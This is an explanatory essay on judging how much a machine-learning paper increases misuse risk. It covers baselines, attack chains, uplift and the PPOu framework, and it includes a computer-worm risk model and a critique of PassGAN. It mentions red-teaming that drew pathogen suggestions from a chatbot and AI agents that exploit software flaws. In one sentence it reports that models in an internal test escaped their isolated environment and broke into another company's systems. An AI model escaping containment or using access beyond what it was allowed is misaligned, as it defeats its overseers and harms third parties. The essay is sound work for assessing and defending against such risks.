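# How to judge whether a machine-learning paper advances a harmful capability

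## The question a transfer estimate answers

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and much of machine learning is dual-use. Software that imitates a person's voice helps translators and audio editors, but it also helps a fraudster phone an employee in the boss's voice. Machine-learning researchers mostly publish openly, often with code and trained models, so reviewers, funders and journalists regularly see papers with striking results, and someone has to judge whether those results help anyone do harm. The *transfer* of a published result is how much it increases real actors' ability to carry out a specified harm.

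Estimates of transfer can conflict because they answer different questions. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) checked seven studies of how people might misuse open foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that anyone can download. They consider an analysis complete if it identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, gives evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states its assumptions. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues argue that none of the six could show on its own that open models had raised the risk to society, though they do not call the studies wrong. They attribute much of the disagreement over open models to studies covering different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

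### Five things to fix

No one can answer the question for a single paper without first specifying the artefact, harm, threat actor, baseline and time period.

The artefact is whatever the authors release. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each benefits different people. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) give the example of artificial faces. Researchers could generate fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without technical skill. Until then, people who set up fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose. A paper may also release only an idea, such as using a cloned voice in a phishing call,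 and Ovadya and Whittlestone count that as a hazard too if it reaches criminals who had not thought of it. Authors can use staged release, publishing a result or model in steps with time between them to watch for misuse, or tiered access, publishing the paper openly but giving sensitive data or code only to vetted applicants. Either choice changes the artefact and therefore the estimate.

The harm has to be specific enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad because it covers both writing malware and finding flaws in software. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two narrower harms, they reached different conclusions about the same class of models. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged it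 considerable for sexualised fake images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and victims had already come forward.

A threat actor is the person or group assumed to attempt the harm, described by skill, money, time and aim. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes each actor as standing on a ladder with some rungs already in place. An AI model can explain uranium enrichment, but a lone amateur without centrifuges is still no closer to a bomb. A state with a civilian nuclear programme starts much higher up the ladder. Most serious harms require an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. The bottleneck is the step that most limits success or costs the most, and it differs between actors. It is often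 tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and a paper may supply very little of it.

The baseline is what the actor could already do with existing tools, the internet and other people's help. Open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but Kapoor and colleagues note that the same information is on the public internet, so an analyst will find a danger here only if the baseline leaves out the internet. The right baseline is not always obvious. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from attackers who use little or no AI, which suits their aim of measuring what AI as a whole adds. The same baseline would overstate what a single new paper adds, because its readers already have capable general-purpose models.

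How to treat rival publications is also disputed. If another group will publish the same finding next month, a strict estimate should credit the first paper with only a month's head start. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, and they treat both as reducing the importance of publishing. But they exclude the "someone else will publish it" argument from the decision because every group could make it, and they want researchers to ask what policy they would choose for the whole field. That is a sound rule for deciding whether to publish, but it doesn't change the size of one paper's effect, so the estimate and the decision are best kept separate.

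The last part of the question is the time period. Ovadya and Whittlestone observed in 2019 that Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. A low estimate would have been right for those three years, but would have implied nothing about the next ten. Judgements also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues made their assessment of software flaws in February 2024. According to the CSIS essay, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal test had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The essay does not trace the break-in to openly downloadable models, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but nobody should now reuse that finding without redoing the assessment.

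With all five in place, the question might be how much releasing this paper's code without the trained model raises the chance that a lone fraudster with ordinary programming skill, who already has commercial chatbots and voice software, will talk a mid-sized company into a fraudulent bank transfer within twelve months.

### From a probability to an amount of harm

Let p0 be the actor's chance of success without the paper and p1 the chance with it, everything else staying the same. The paper's marginal contribution, the difference it makes beyond the baseline, is

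p1 − p0.

The result can be negative. A paper may alert defenders to a vulnerability, and if they fix it within the chosen period, p1 falls below p0.

Writers often report the ratio p1/p0 instead of the difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. Suppose one paper raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, which triples it but adds only 0.2 percentage points. A second paper raises the chance from 40% to 50%. Its ratio is only 1.25, but its difference of 10 points is fifty times larger than the first paper's. The ratio is also very sensitive to errors when the baseline is tiny. If the true p0 for the first paper is 0.01%, an error that would be hard to detect, the ratio rises from 3 to 30, while the difference rises only from 0.2 to 0.29 points.

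Medicine has studied this problem for longer. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study done with the BBC, describes how headline writers favour relative figures, which sound more dramatic, but readers who don't know the base rate cannot tell an alarming increase from a negligible one. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design aids for patients, relative figures exaggerate most when the baseline risk is small. The baseline risk of most catastrophic misuse is very small. Systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that people judged effects more accurately when they saw the percentages with and without treatment. An assessor of a paper can easily do the same by giving p0 and p1, from which readers can work out both the ratio and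 the difference.

A small difference is not always a small harm, however, because harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Murray and colleagues write the expected yearly damage from one type of attack as a combination of four factors, which in the simplest case multiply:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

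The rise from 0.1% to 0.3% means two extra successes at a thousand attempts a year, and 20,000 at ten million, a plausible scale for automated fraud.

A paper can also do harm without improving anyone's odds. Suppose ten experts each try once a year and succeed 20% of the time, for two expected successes. A paper then releases an easy tool that draws in ninety novices, who each try once a year and succeed 5% of the time. The expected number of successes rises from 2 to 6.5, but the average success rate drops from 20% to 6.5%, so someone who looked only at the average would think the paper had made attackers worse. In the nine cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, all four factors contributed to the added risk from AI, and none accounted for most of it. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the result is reason enough to estimate more than p1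 − p0.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the study of misuse into three questions, each answered with different evidence: whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice.

| Stage | Question | Evidence accepted | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
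| Plausibility | Can it be done at all? | Red-teaming and stress tests; probing by other AI models | Whether a failure reflects the system or the tester's lack of skill |
| Performance | How well does it work? | Fixed benchmarks; laboratory, survey and field experiments; models of the marginal utility to bad actors | Whether the results carry over to real attacks |
| Observed use | Do people do it? | Monitoring by AI providers; journalism and open-source investigation; incident databases | How much misuse goes unseen, and how it differs from the rest |

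The bar for plausibility is low. Red-teamers, who play the part of an adversary, need only one success, and sometimes a near miss is enough. For example, a system that designs new harmless chemicals might plausibly design harmful ones. Such findings are useful before release but easy to overinterpret afterwards. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. The exercise therefore belonged to the first stage, though its audience took it as an answer to the second.

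Performance studies make that comparison, or one like it. In a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the machine's letters only a few per cent less often. The experiment shows that a campaign of fake constituents could work. It doesn't show whether anyone will run one, and forecasts about that overestimate some threats and underestimate others. In the 1980s American analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that arrived was criminals using encryption to hide.

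Goldstein and Sastry built the framework for general-purpose systems and expressly exclude tools made for one narrow task, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a paper. Choosing which misuses to test is easier, because a paper usually has a few obvious ones while a general model has an almost endless number. But a paper is not a working system, and somebody must first rebuild the method from what was released. Reproduction is therefore part of the plausibility question, and a failed attempt may show only that the tester was less able than an attacker would be. Observed use is also harder to establish, because no one keeps logs of who has read a paper, whereas the company behind a chatbot can search its logs for abuse. By the time a paper's method turns up in a criminal tool, the tool usually includes other people's work as well.

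A single paper may be the wrong unit to assess. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a composition problem, in which two papers that are harmless separately enable serious misuse together, and a slow drip, in which a field advances through steps too small to look dangerous individually. Shevlane and Dafoe say that their framework can apply to a single publication, but they recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to develop from it, since work on generating images later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornography. A cautious assessor can give two figures, one for the artefact as released and one for its likely descendants, with a longer time period and a wider margin of error for the second.

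### Capability, uplift and risk

Reports about dangerous research often confuse capability, uplift and risk. A capability is what a method or system can do under test. Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's performance at a task, measured against the same kind of person without it. Risk, in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. In biology, the CSIS essay gives an example of capability: by 2025, leading models were beating experts on a range of biology and chemistry tests. An example of uplift is that non-experts with such a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds, it would raise a 10% chance to about 34%, not 47%. The uplift was in writing, and in a laboratory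 trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same gap in biology generally, with large uplift in information and low, uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps. None of these figures is a risk, since none includes how many people want to release a pathogen or what would stop them.

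The word "uplift" needs particular care because organizations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a research institute, used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. It also found that OpenAI had applied the word to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Used that way, "uplift" describes a change in the model's capability.

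Different kinds of evidence about a paper bear on different stages. Reasoning from the text about who could use the result, and which step of the attack chain it would ease, helps assess plausibility and set the baseline. Running the published method tests plausibility directly, and also tests performance if the test includes realistic conditions and rival tools. Trials that compare people with and without the tool measure performance when people use it. Where no one can run a trial, expert elicitation can provisionally estimate performance and future use. This is a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists and combining them. Some forecasting exercises also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. Evidence of observed use has to come from tracing published methods into criminal tools, forums and recorded incidents.

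## Reasoning from the paper about who gains and which step changes

An assessor can narrow the estimate a good deal before anyone runs the paper's code, using only the text, knowledge of the field and the record of past attacks.

### What attackers and defenders each gain

A publication helps attackers only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask first whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, and they warn against considering only the most capable attacker. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who could have written the paper, but many other groups have less talent and computing power. The answer also depends on the part of the paper, because very few people outside the research community could have had the original idea, but many groups can rebuild a model from a published description.

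Attackers have to notice the paper, understand it and use it. At one extreme, the paper contains everything the harm requires, and at the other, readers must add a lot of money, equipment and skill. The amount they must add can change after publication. When OpenAI held back part of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful in disinformation campaigns. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that later research soon began to make the text easier to steer.

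Work meant for defence can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that both writes fake news and detects it. The paper used the detector to filter Grover's own articles and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. A propagandist with the detector could do the same before posting anything. In some other cases, knowledge that helps one side is less useful to the other. For example, the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

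The assessor asks the same questions about defenders' prior knowledge and ability, then asks whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the paper reveals one of them. If the misuse is obvious, the warning adds little. Disclosing a software flaw usually does more good than harm, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Voice cloning is harder still to fix. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects cloned voices might help, but someone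 would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than it helps defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. One of their reasons is that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to have found the insight without the paper. They argue from general features of the field and don't count cases, so an assessor should use their factors as questions to ask about each paper rather than assume that their overall conclusion applies.

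### The Goldilocks zone

These factors imply that a paper helps some attackers much more than others. The least capable cannot apply it, and the most capable would have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". The zone extends up to almost every expert if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and down to people with hardly any skill if the release is a program that anyone can run.

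One publication can have several zones, because its parts help different people. A strong new insight matters most to capable groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to less capable groups, since experts can rewrite it from the paper. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, matter to people who could not afford to train the model. If the lone fraudster from the earlier example, who has ordinary programming skill, gets the code without the trained model, the assessor would want to know how much training costs. The fraudster is inside the zone if it costs a few hundred dollars, but if it costs a few million, the release mainly helps organised groups.

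### The arithmetic of an attack chain

Once the actor is clear, the assessor can list the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways engineers in other industries do this. Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes, while event tree analysis starts from a first event and follows what could happen next. Here is an invented chain for the fraudster, with invented probabilities.

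| Step | Chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded | Most that perfecting this step could multiply the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a company and learn who approves payments | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2. Collect usable recordings of the boss | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3. Hold a live conversation in the cloned voice | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4. Get the payment past the company's checks | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5. Move the money before the bank recalls it | 0.4 | 2.5 |

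All five steps must succeed, so the chances multiply:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002.

The fraudster succeeds in one attempt out of 500, a chance of 0.002. Suppose a paper automates the search for companies and raises the chance of success at that step from 0.5 to 0.9. The total chance rises to 0.0036. If a different paper instead removes the delay from cloned speech and raises the chance of a convincing live conversation from 0.1 to 0.5, the total rises to 0.010. Both papers add 0.4 to one step, but the marginal contribution is 0.0016 for the search tool and 0.008 for the faster voice.

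Raising a step's chance of success from q to r multiplies the total by r/q. Since r cannot exceed 1, a paper that improves only that step can multiply the total by at most 1/q, the limit given in the last column of the table. This limit is useful when a paper reports a spectacular result, because even a perfect search tool would at most double the fraudster's chances. It also shows how much difficulty remains after a bottleneck is removed, since even with a flawless cloned voice the fraudster would still fail 98 times out of 100.

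Costs add instead of multiplying, but a similar limit applies, because making a step free saves no more than that step's share of the total. If finding the company takes 10% of the cost of an attempt, a tool that does it for free lets a budget for 100 attempts cover 111. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Rodriguez and colleagues analysed cyberattacks this way. Rodriguez's team asked experts which steps took at least 10% of an attack's resources, called those steps the bottlenecks, and measured how far AI reduced their cost. Murray and colleagues put more emphasis on probabilities, which they think may carry over better from one kind of harm to another.

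For crimes committed for money, the two calculations should be done together. If each attempt costs the fraudster $1,000 and a successful one brings in $200,000, then at a success rate of 0.002 the average takings are $400 an attempt, and the fraud loses money. The free search tool cuts the cost to $900, which is still a loss. The faster voice raises the average takings to $2,000, which makes the fraud profitable. More people may then attempt it, and the chain's success rate doesn't include that effect.

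### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Assessors often estimate each step separately, which gives the wrong total when the same skill helps at several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps and is tried by two equally large groups. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time, and unskilled attackers 10% of the time. The average at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%. The actual rate is 41%, and almost all the successful attacks are by skilled attackers.

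A bottleneck matters less when the fraudster can retry. If he can call ten employees who don't tell each other about the calls, a 10% chance per call becomes a 65% chance that at least one call works. His overall chance of success is then 1.3% without the new voice method and 2.0% with it, so the paper multiplies his chances by about 1.5 instead of five. Retries help much less if the first failed call alerts the company.

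An attacker may also have another way to complete the step. Suppose the fraudster could hire a good human impersonator for the same money and succeed at the conversation 40% of the time. The baseline for the whole chain is then 0.008, and the paper adds only 0.002. Assessors who list a single route can therefore overestimate what a paper adds, or miss a danger if the paper opens a route they did not list.

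A general method may improve several steps at once. Doubling each of the chances of collecting recordings, holding the conversation and moving the money would raise the total eightfold, to 0.016, more than the fivefold gain from the faster voice. This matters most for papers that improve general-purpose AI models. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that an AI good at one difficult programming task in an attack would probably be good at the others too, because they all depend on its general coding ability.

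The number of steps an analyst chooses can bias the result. Ten steps with a 90% chance of success each give a 35% chance overall, and twenty give 12%, so splitting steps without raising their probabilities makes an attack look harder than it is. Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models for similar reasons. More parameters give an analyst more choices that outsiders find hard to check, and correlated parameters amplify any error.

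### How long the difference lasts

If an equivalent method would appear in T months anyway, the paper's effect lasts about T months. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and the faster voice raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.008. That adds eight thefts a year, so the paper causes about two extra thefts if T is 3 and sixteen if T is 24.

The rival method has to be equivalent for the same actor. A competing paper without code may end the first paper's effect on expert groups but not its effect on the fraudster. T also has to be estimated as if the first paper had never appeared. If the rivals built on it, the gap between the two publications is shorter than the true T. If criminals need time to turn the code into a working tool, the effect comes later, perhaps after the period of the assessment, but it is no shorter, because they would have needed the same time with the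 rival's method.

Halstead and Righetti suggest that AI developers setting safety thresholds for misuse should mainly consider the first six to twelve months after a release. Openly downloadable models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, have trailed the best models by about six months, so attackers can soon switch to them. The same period is a sensible starting point for judging a paper whose result a slightly later general model would reproduce, but it is too short for a paper whose insight few people could have had.

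### From a better step to more attacks

A larger probability still describes only what attackers could do. Kapoor and colleagues provide a six-step framework, from identifying the threat to stating the assumptions, for comparing such estimates with existing risks and defences. They built it for open models, but an assessor can apply it to a paper's artefact.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate each step with sexualised fake images. The threat comes from individuals and online groups who target both people they know and public figures. The existing risk was already large, since Photoshop and face-swapping tools were widely available and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. The existing defence was mainly that online platforms removed the pictures. The added risk was that non-experts could now make images of a chosen person. On the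 ease of defence, Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image models that run on a phone, but feasible to act against versions tailored to this abuse. Their main uncertainty was whether the abuse would move to small or encrypted platforms.

Later readers can use the last step to decide when to redo the work. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws rested on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and anyone can check whether that still holds. The six steps cover only harms that someone has already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the steps do not settle whether to release something, because they leave out the benefits.

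Criminals may not adopt a method even if it is useful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list four reasons attackers adopt a technology: it lowers their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, needs little skill, or gets past existing defences at least as well as what they use now. They add that the damage depends on who adopts it, whether the attack is of a new kind, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before. The faster voice would score well on cost and perhaps on evading suspicion. It would score poorly on ease of use if its developers released only research code, and on scale if every call needed its own recordings and research.

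These factors explain why attackers ignored some papers. A 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny, carefully computed changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda counted more than 18,000 citations of the paper but found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. The factors are a weak guide to when attackers will adopt a technique, though. Phishing emails written by language models seemed to meet all four, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda still saw little sign of wide adoption.

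### A full model: AI-assisted computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), combined these elements to assess the risk from computer worms, malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They considered worms that wipe or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which in 2017 caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They asked how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time work. By that term they mean code that takes control of widely used software on more than ten million systems, with high privileges and without the victim doing anything.

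Halstead and Righetti chose this step because they think it is the bottleneck. Their best evidence is what happened after hackers leaked such exploits from America's National Security Agency in April 2017. The agency had reportedly spent nearly a year developing the best-known one. WannaCry followed within a month of the leak and NotPetya within three, and no other worm has done comparable damage since 2009. The rest of the work is still difficult. They attribute both worms to states, WannaCry's code was full of mistakes, and no lone hacker or criminal gang managed a major worm before most users had installed the patch.

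The table gives their own estimates of whether each class of actor could do the work within a year. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the last one covers the case where somebody publishes a working exploit, as happened in 2017.

| Actor | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given an exploit | Can do both | Gain if an exploit is public (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
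| Hobbyist hacker | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% | 8 |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 2% | 31 |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 67 |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 5 |

Teams in the middle gain most from the exploit, because hobbyists can do little with it and the strongest states hardly need it. The table also treats the steps as independent when they are not. A team able to write an elite exploit could very probably manage the rest of the worm, so a team's true chance of doing both is likely to be nearer 6% than 2%, and the gain correspondingly smaller.

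Capability does harm only if someone wants to use it. For each class *i*, Halstead and Righetti multiply capability by willingness, the chance that at least one actor in the class would launch such a worm if able to. This gives p*i*, the chance of an attack from that class within a year. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5),

and they multiply it by the damage an attack would do. They run the calculation once without the new AI capability and once with it, and the difference is the marginal damage. If the chance of an attack rose from 20% to 50% and an attack cost $10 billion, for example, the marginal damage would be $3 billion a year. The formula treats the five classes as independent, and it covers only the first major attack, since that attack might prompt either better security or imitators.

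Using their own inputs and those of a small group of experts and forecasters, Halstead and Righetti estimated the marginal damage at roughly $1–10 billion a year. Within each group of estimators, the 90% confidence interval for expected damage spanned one to two orders of magnitude. The groups also disagreed about which actors posed most of the danger, which matters when choosing a safeguard. Halstead and Righetti checked the baseline against history. Two such worms between 2009 and 2025 imply about a 13% chance of one in any given year and average damage of about $1 billion.

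The main formula leaves out the benefits to defenders, which Halstead and Righetti discuss separately. AI helps attackers write exploits and helps software companies write patches, but users still take time to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after such a capability arrives. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit as companies replace old software with versions tested with AI before release. The longer-term balance is unclear.

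To apply the model to one paper, an assessor would keep willingness and damage fixed and change only the capabilities the paper affects. A new method for writing exploits would change the first column of the table. A paper on how worms spread would change the second column, but it would help a lone hacker very little if they still had no exploit.

Events in 2026 show how quickly such a model can become outdated. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox. An earlier Claude model had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative, and they cannot rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards,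 would meet their threshold.

The other development concerns worms that change their behaviour after release, which their model excludes. In June 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described a prototype that works out its attacks as it spreads, using the computing power of machines it has already infected. According to Scientific American, it ran only in an isolated virtual environment, and such worms are especially dangerous because they do not depend on a single weakness. The paper calls for a second chain, in which many ordinary weaknesses replace one elite exploit. An assessor who used only the GovAI table might wrongly conclude that the paper adds nothing, because it changes neither column much. It is unknown how well the second chain would work outside a laboratory, and Guan and colleagues withheld some operational details, which makes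 it harder for others to follow.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

All these calculations start from guesses. If each of the five probabilities in the fraudster's chain could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could lie between 0.00006 and 0.064, a thousandfold range. Independent errors would partly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as an assessor who overrates criminals in general, would not. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a range for each input, and then combine thousands of random draws from those ranges, which shows how uncertain the total is but cannot reduce that uncertainty.

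The claim that the faster voice multiplies the fraudster's chances by five depends only on the two figures for the live conversation, because the other steps cancel out of the ratio. The marginal contribution of 0.008 is less reliable because it depends on all five steps. Desk analysis is therefore better for ranking papers that affect the same chain than for estimating how much harm any of them will do. It also shows which measurement would help most. For the faster voice, that is the new method's chance of success on a live call, which the assessor put at 0.5 and nobody can settle without running the code.

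## Testing the published method directly

Running a published method can replace some of the assessor's guesses with measurements, and many of the tests need no human subjects. For the faster voice, an assessor could measure the delay before each reply, count how often the speech breaks down, and check whether the code runs on an ordinary laptop. Finding out whether an employee would believe the voice requires a trial with people. Later tests cost more, so it makes sense to reproduce the result first, then compare it with the best existing tool, remove favourable conditions one at a time, and measure reliability and cost per success. Testing how much a well-resourced user could achieve with the method is worthwhile only after those steps.

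### Reproducing the result

The assessor should start with only what the authors released and record everything else the reproduction needed, such as missing code, expensive hardware or weeks of a specialist's time, because an attacker would have to supply the same things.

*PassGAN* (Hitaj and Ateniese, 2017) is a good example. It introduced a neural network, also called PassGAN, that guesses passwords. Websites normally store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. A thief who steals the hashes guesses passwords, scrambles each guess in the same way and looks for matches. Conventional programs such as HashCat and John the Ripper guess by applying hand-written rules to known words and leaked passwords, for example by adding digits to the end. PassGAN instead learns patterns from leaked passwords. One part of the network generates passwords, another part tries to tell them from real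 ones, and training them against each other improves both.

Outsiders could not easily check the first version of PassGAN. Weir (2017), in *Re: 'PassGAN: A Deep Learning Approach'*, a message to a mailing list for users of John the Ripper, knew of no public code and had to judge the method from the text. Hitaj and Ateniese later found a fault in their own program, and correcting it roughly quadrupled the rate at which PassGAN produced new passwords, so even a perfect copy of the first version would have made the method look weaker than it was. When Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, rebuilt PassGAN and five other password guessers, they first checked that their versions gave results close to the published ones, since a poor result could otherwise be due to errors in the copy.

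### Comparing it with the best existing tool

Hitaj and Ateniese reported that PassGAN could outperform both rule-based programs and the best machine-learning tools. They tested it on almost two million passwords from RockYou, a website whose passwords leaked in 2009, after removing any that also appeared in the training data. The table compares it with some of the other tools, including FLA, an earlier neural network from Carnegie Mellon University.

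| Existing tool | Its guesses (billions) | Passwords matched | Guesses PassGAN needed to match as many (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper, SpiderLab rules | 1.0 | 23.3% | 1.4 |
| HashCat, gen2 rules | 1.0 | 30.2% | 4.8 |
| HashCat, Best64 rules | 0.36 | 31.8% | 5.1 |
| FLA | 0.75 | 33.0% | 6.0 |

A new method can look impressive when compared with a weak enough rival. PassGAN eventually overtook every rival, but it needed 14 times as many guesses as HashCat with the Best64 rules and eight times as many as FLA. It looks nearly as efficient as John the Ripper with the SpiderLab rules, but Weir had already objected that those rules were an odd choice when the program's default rules were available.

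The paper's best-known claim was that PassGAN and HashCat together matched 51–73% more passwords than HashCat alone. But HashCat stopped after 360 million guesses and PassGAN then added about seven billion, so almost any competent program in PassGAN's place would have found more passwords. To isolate PassGAN's contribution, an assessor would have to give another tool as many extra guesses. Weir made a similar complaint within weeks of the paper appearing, and advised anyone who wanted to use neural networks to stay with the Carnegie Mellon code.

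In a later, fairer test, Corrias and colleagues trained each system on the same data and allowed each up to 500 million guesses at passwords from eight leaks. On average, PassGAN guessed 8.85% of the passwords and FLA guessed 49.21%. FLA also found most of what the other networks found, so an attacker who already had FLA would gain very little from PassGAN.

The claim grew as people repeated it. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) reported that PassGAN and HashCat together had matched 51–73% of all passwords, when the true shares were 48% for RockYou and 31% for LinkedIn. In 2023 the company Home Security Heroes timed PassGAN on RockYou passwords. TechRadar's *AI can crack most passwords in less than a minute* reported that PassGAN cracked 51% of common passwords within a minute and 65% within an hour. ExtremeTech ran a nearly identical headline, *AI Can Now Crack Most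 Passwords in Less Than a Minute* (2023).

Neither headline compared PassGAN with an older tool. TechRadar also reported that PassGAN cracked seven-character passwords, even those with symbols, in under six minutes. But a standard keyboard allows only about 70 trillion seven-character combinations. A few high-end graphics cards can test 200 billion guesses a second against weakly protected passwords, which is fast enough to try every combination in about six minutes without any AI. Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* reported that Dan Goodin, security editor of Ars Technica, called PassGAN "mostly hype". Drawing on Jeremi Gosney, a password specialist at Yahoo, Goodin argued that PassGAN was no faster than crackers that use no AI.

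Finding the best existing tool also takes some skill. In the tests by Corrias and colleagues, HashCat beat every network except FLA on two small leaks but did worse on large ones. HashCat tries all its rules on one word before moving to the next. With a large word list, it therefore used up its 500 million guesses before reaching most of the words, and an expert might have configured it better.

The low estimate for PassGAN does not extend to its successors. PassGPT, a later password guesser that uses the design of the language model GPT-2, averaged 37.21% and generally beat the conventional tools. It even did slightly better than FLA on passwords of eleven or twelve characters.

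### Removing favourable conditions

Authors usually test a method where it has a good chance of working. An assessor can remove one favourable condition at a time to see which ones the result depends on, then remove them all together, because a method that still works after either of two conditions is removed may fail when both are.

Password guessers do better when they are trained on passwords from the same website as their targets. FLA guessed 60% of the RockYou test passwords after training on other RockYou passwords. It guessed 45% when Corrias and colleagues trained it on passwords from LinkedIn, and 24% when they used passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A limit on password length also helps. Hitaj and Ateniese used only passwords of up to ten characters with PassGAN. When Corrias and colleagues allowed up to twelve, PassGAN guessed fewer than one in a thousand of the passwords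 with eleven or twelve characters.

In hacking tests, the help is often information. In a much-discussed 2024 paper, for example, AI agents that exploited known software flaws received a description of each flaw. The target may also be unusually easy. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks on simulated networks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The entry for such a condition should be "unknown" until someone adds the defences and repeats the test.

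### Reliability and cost per success

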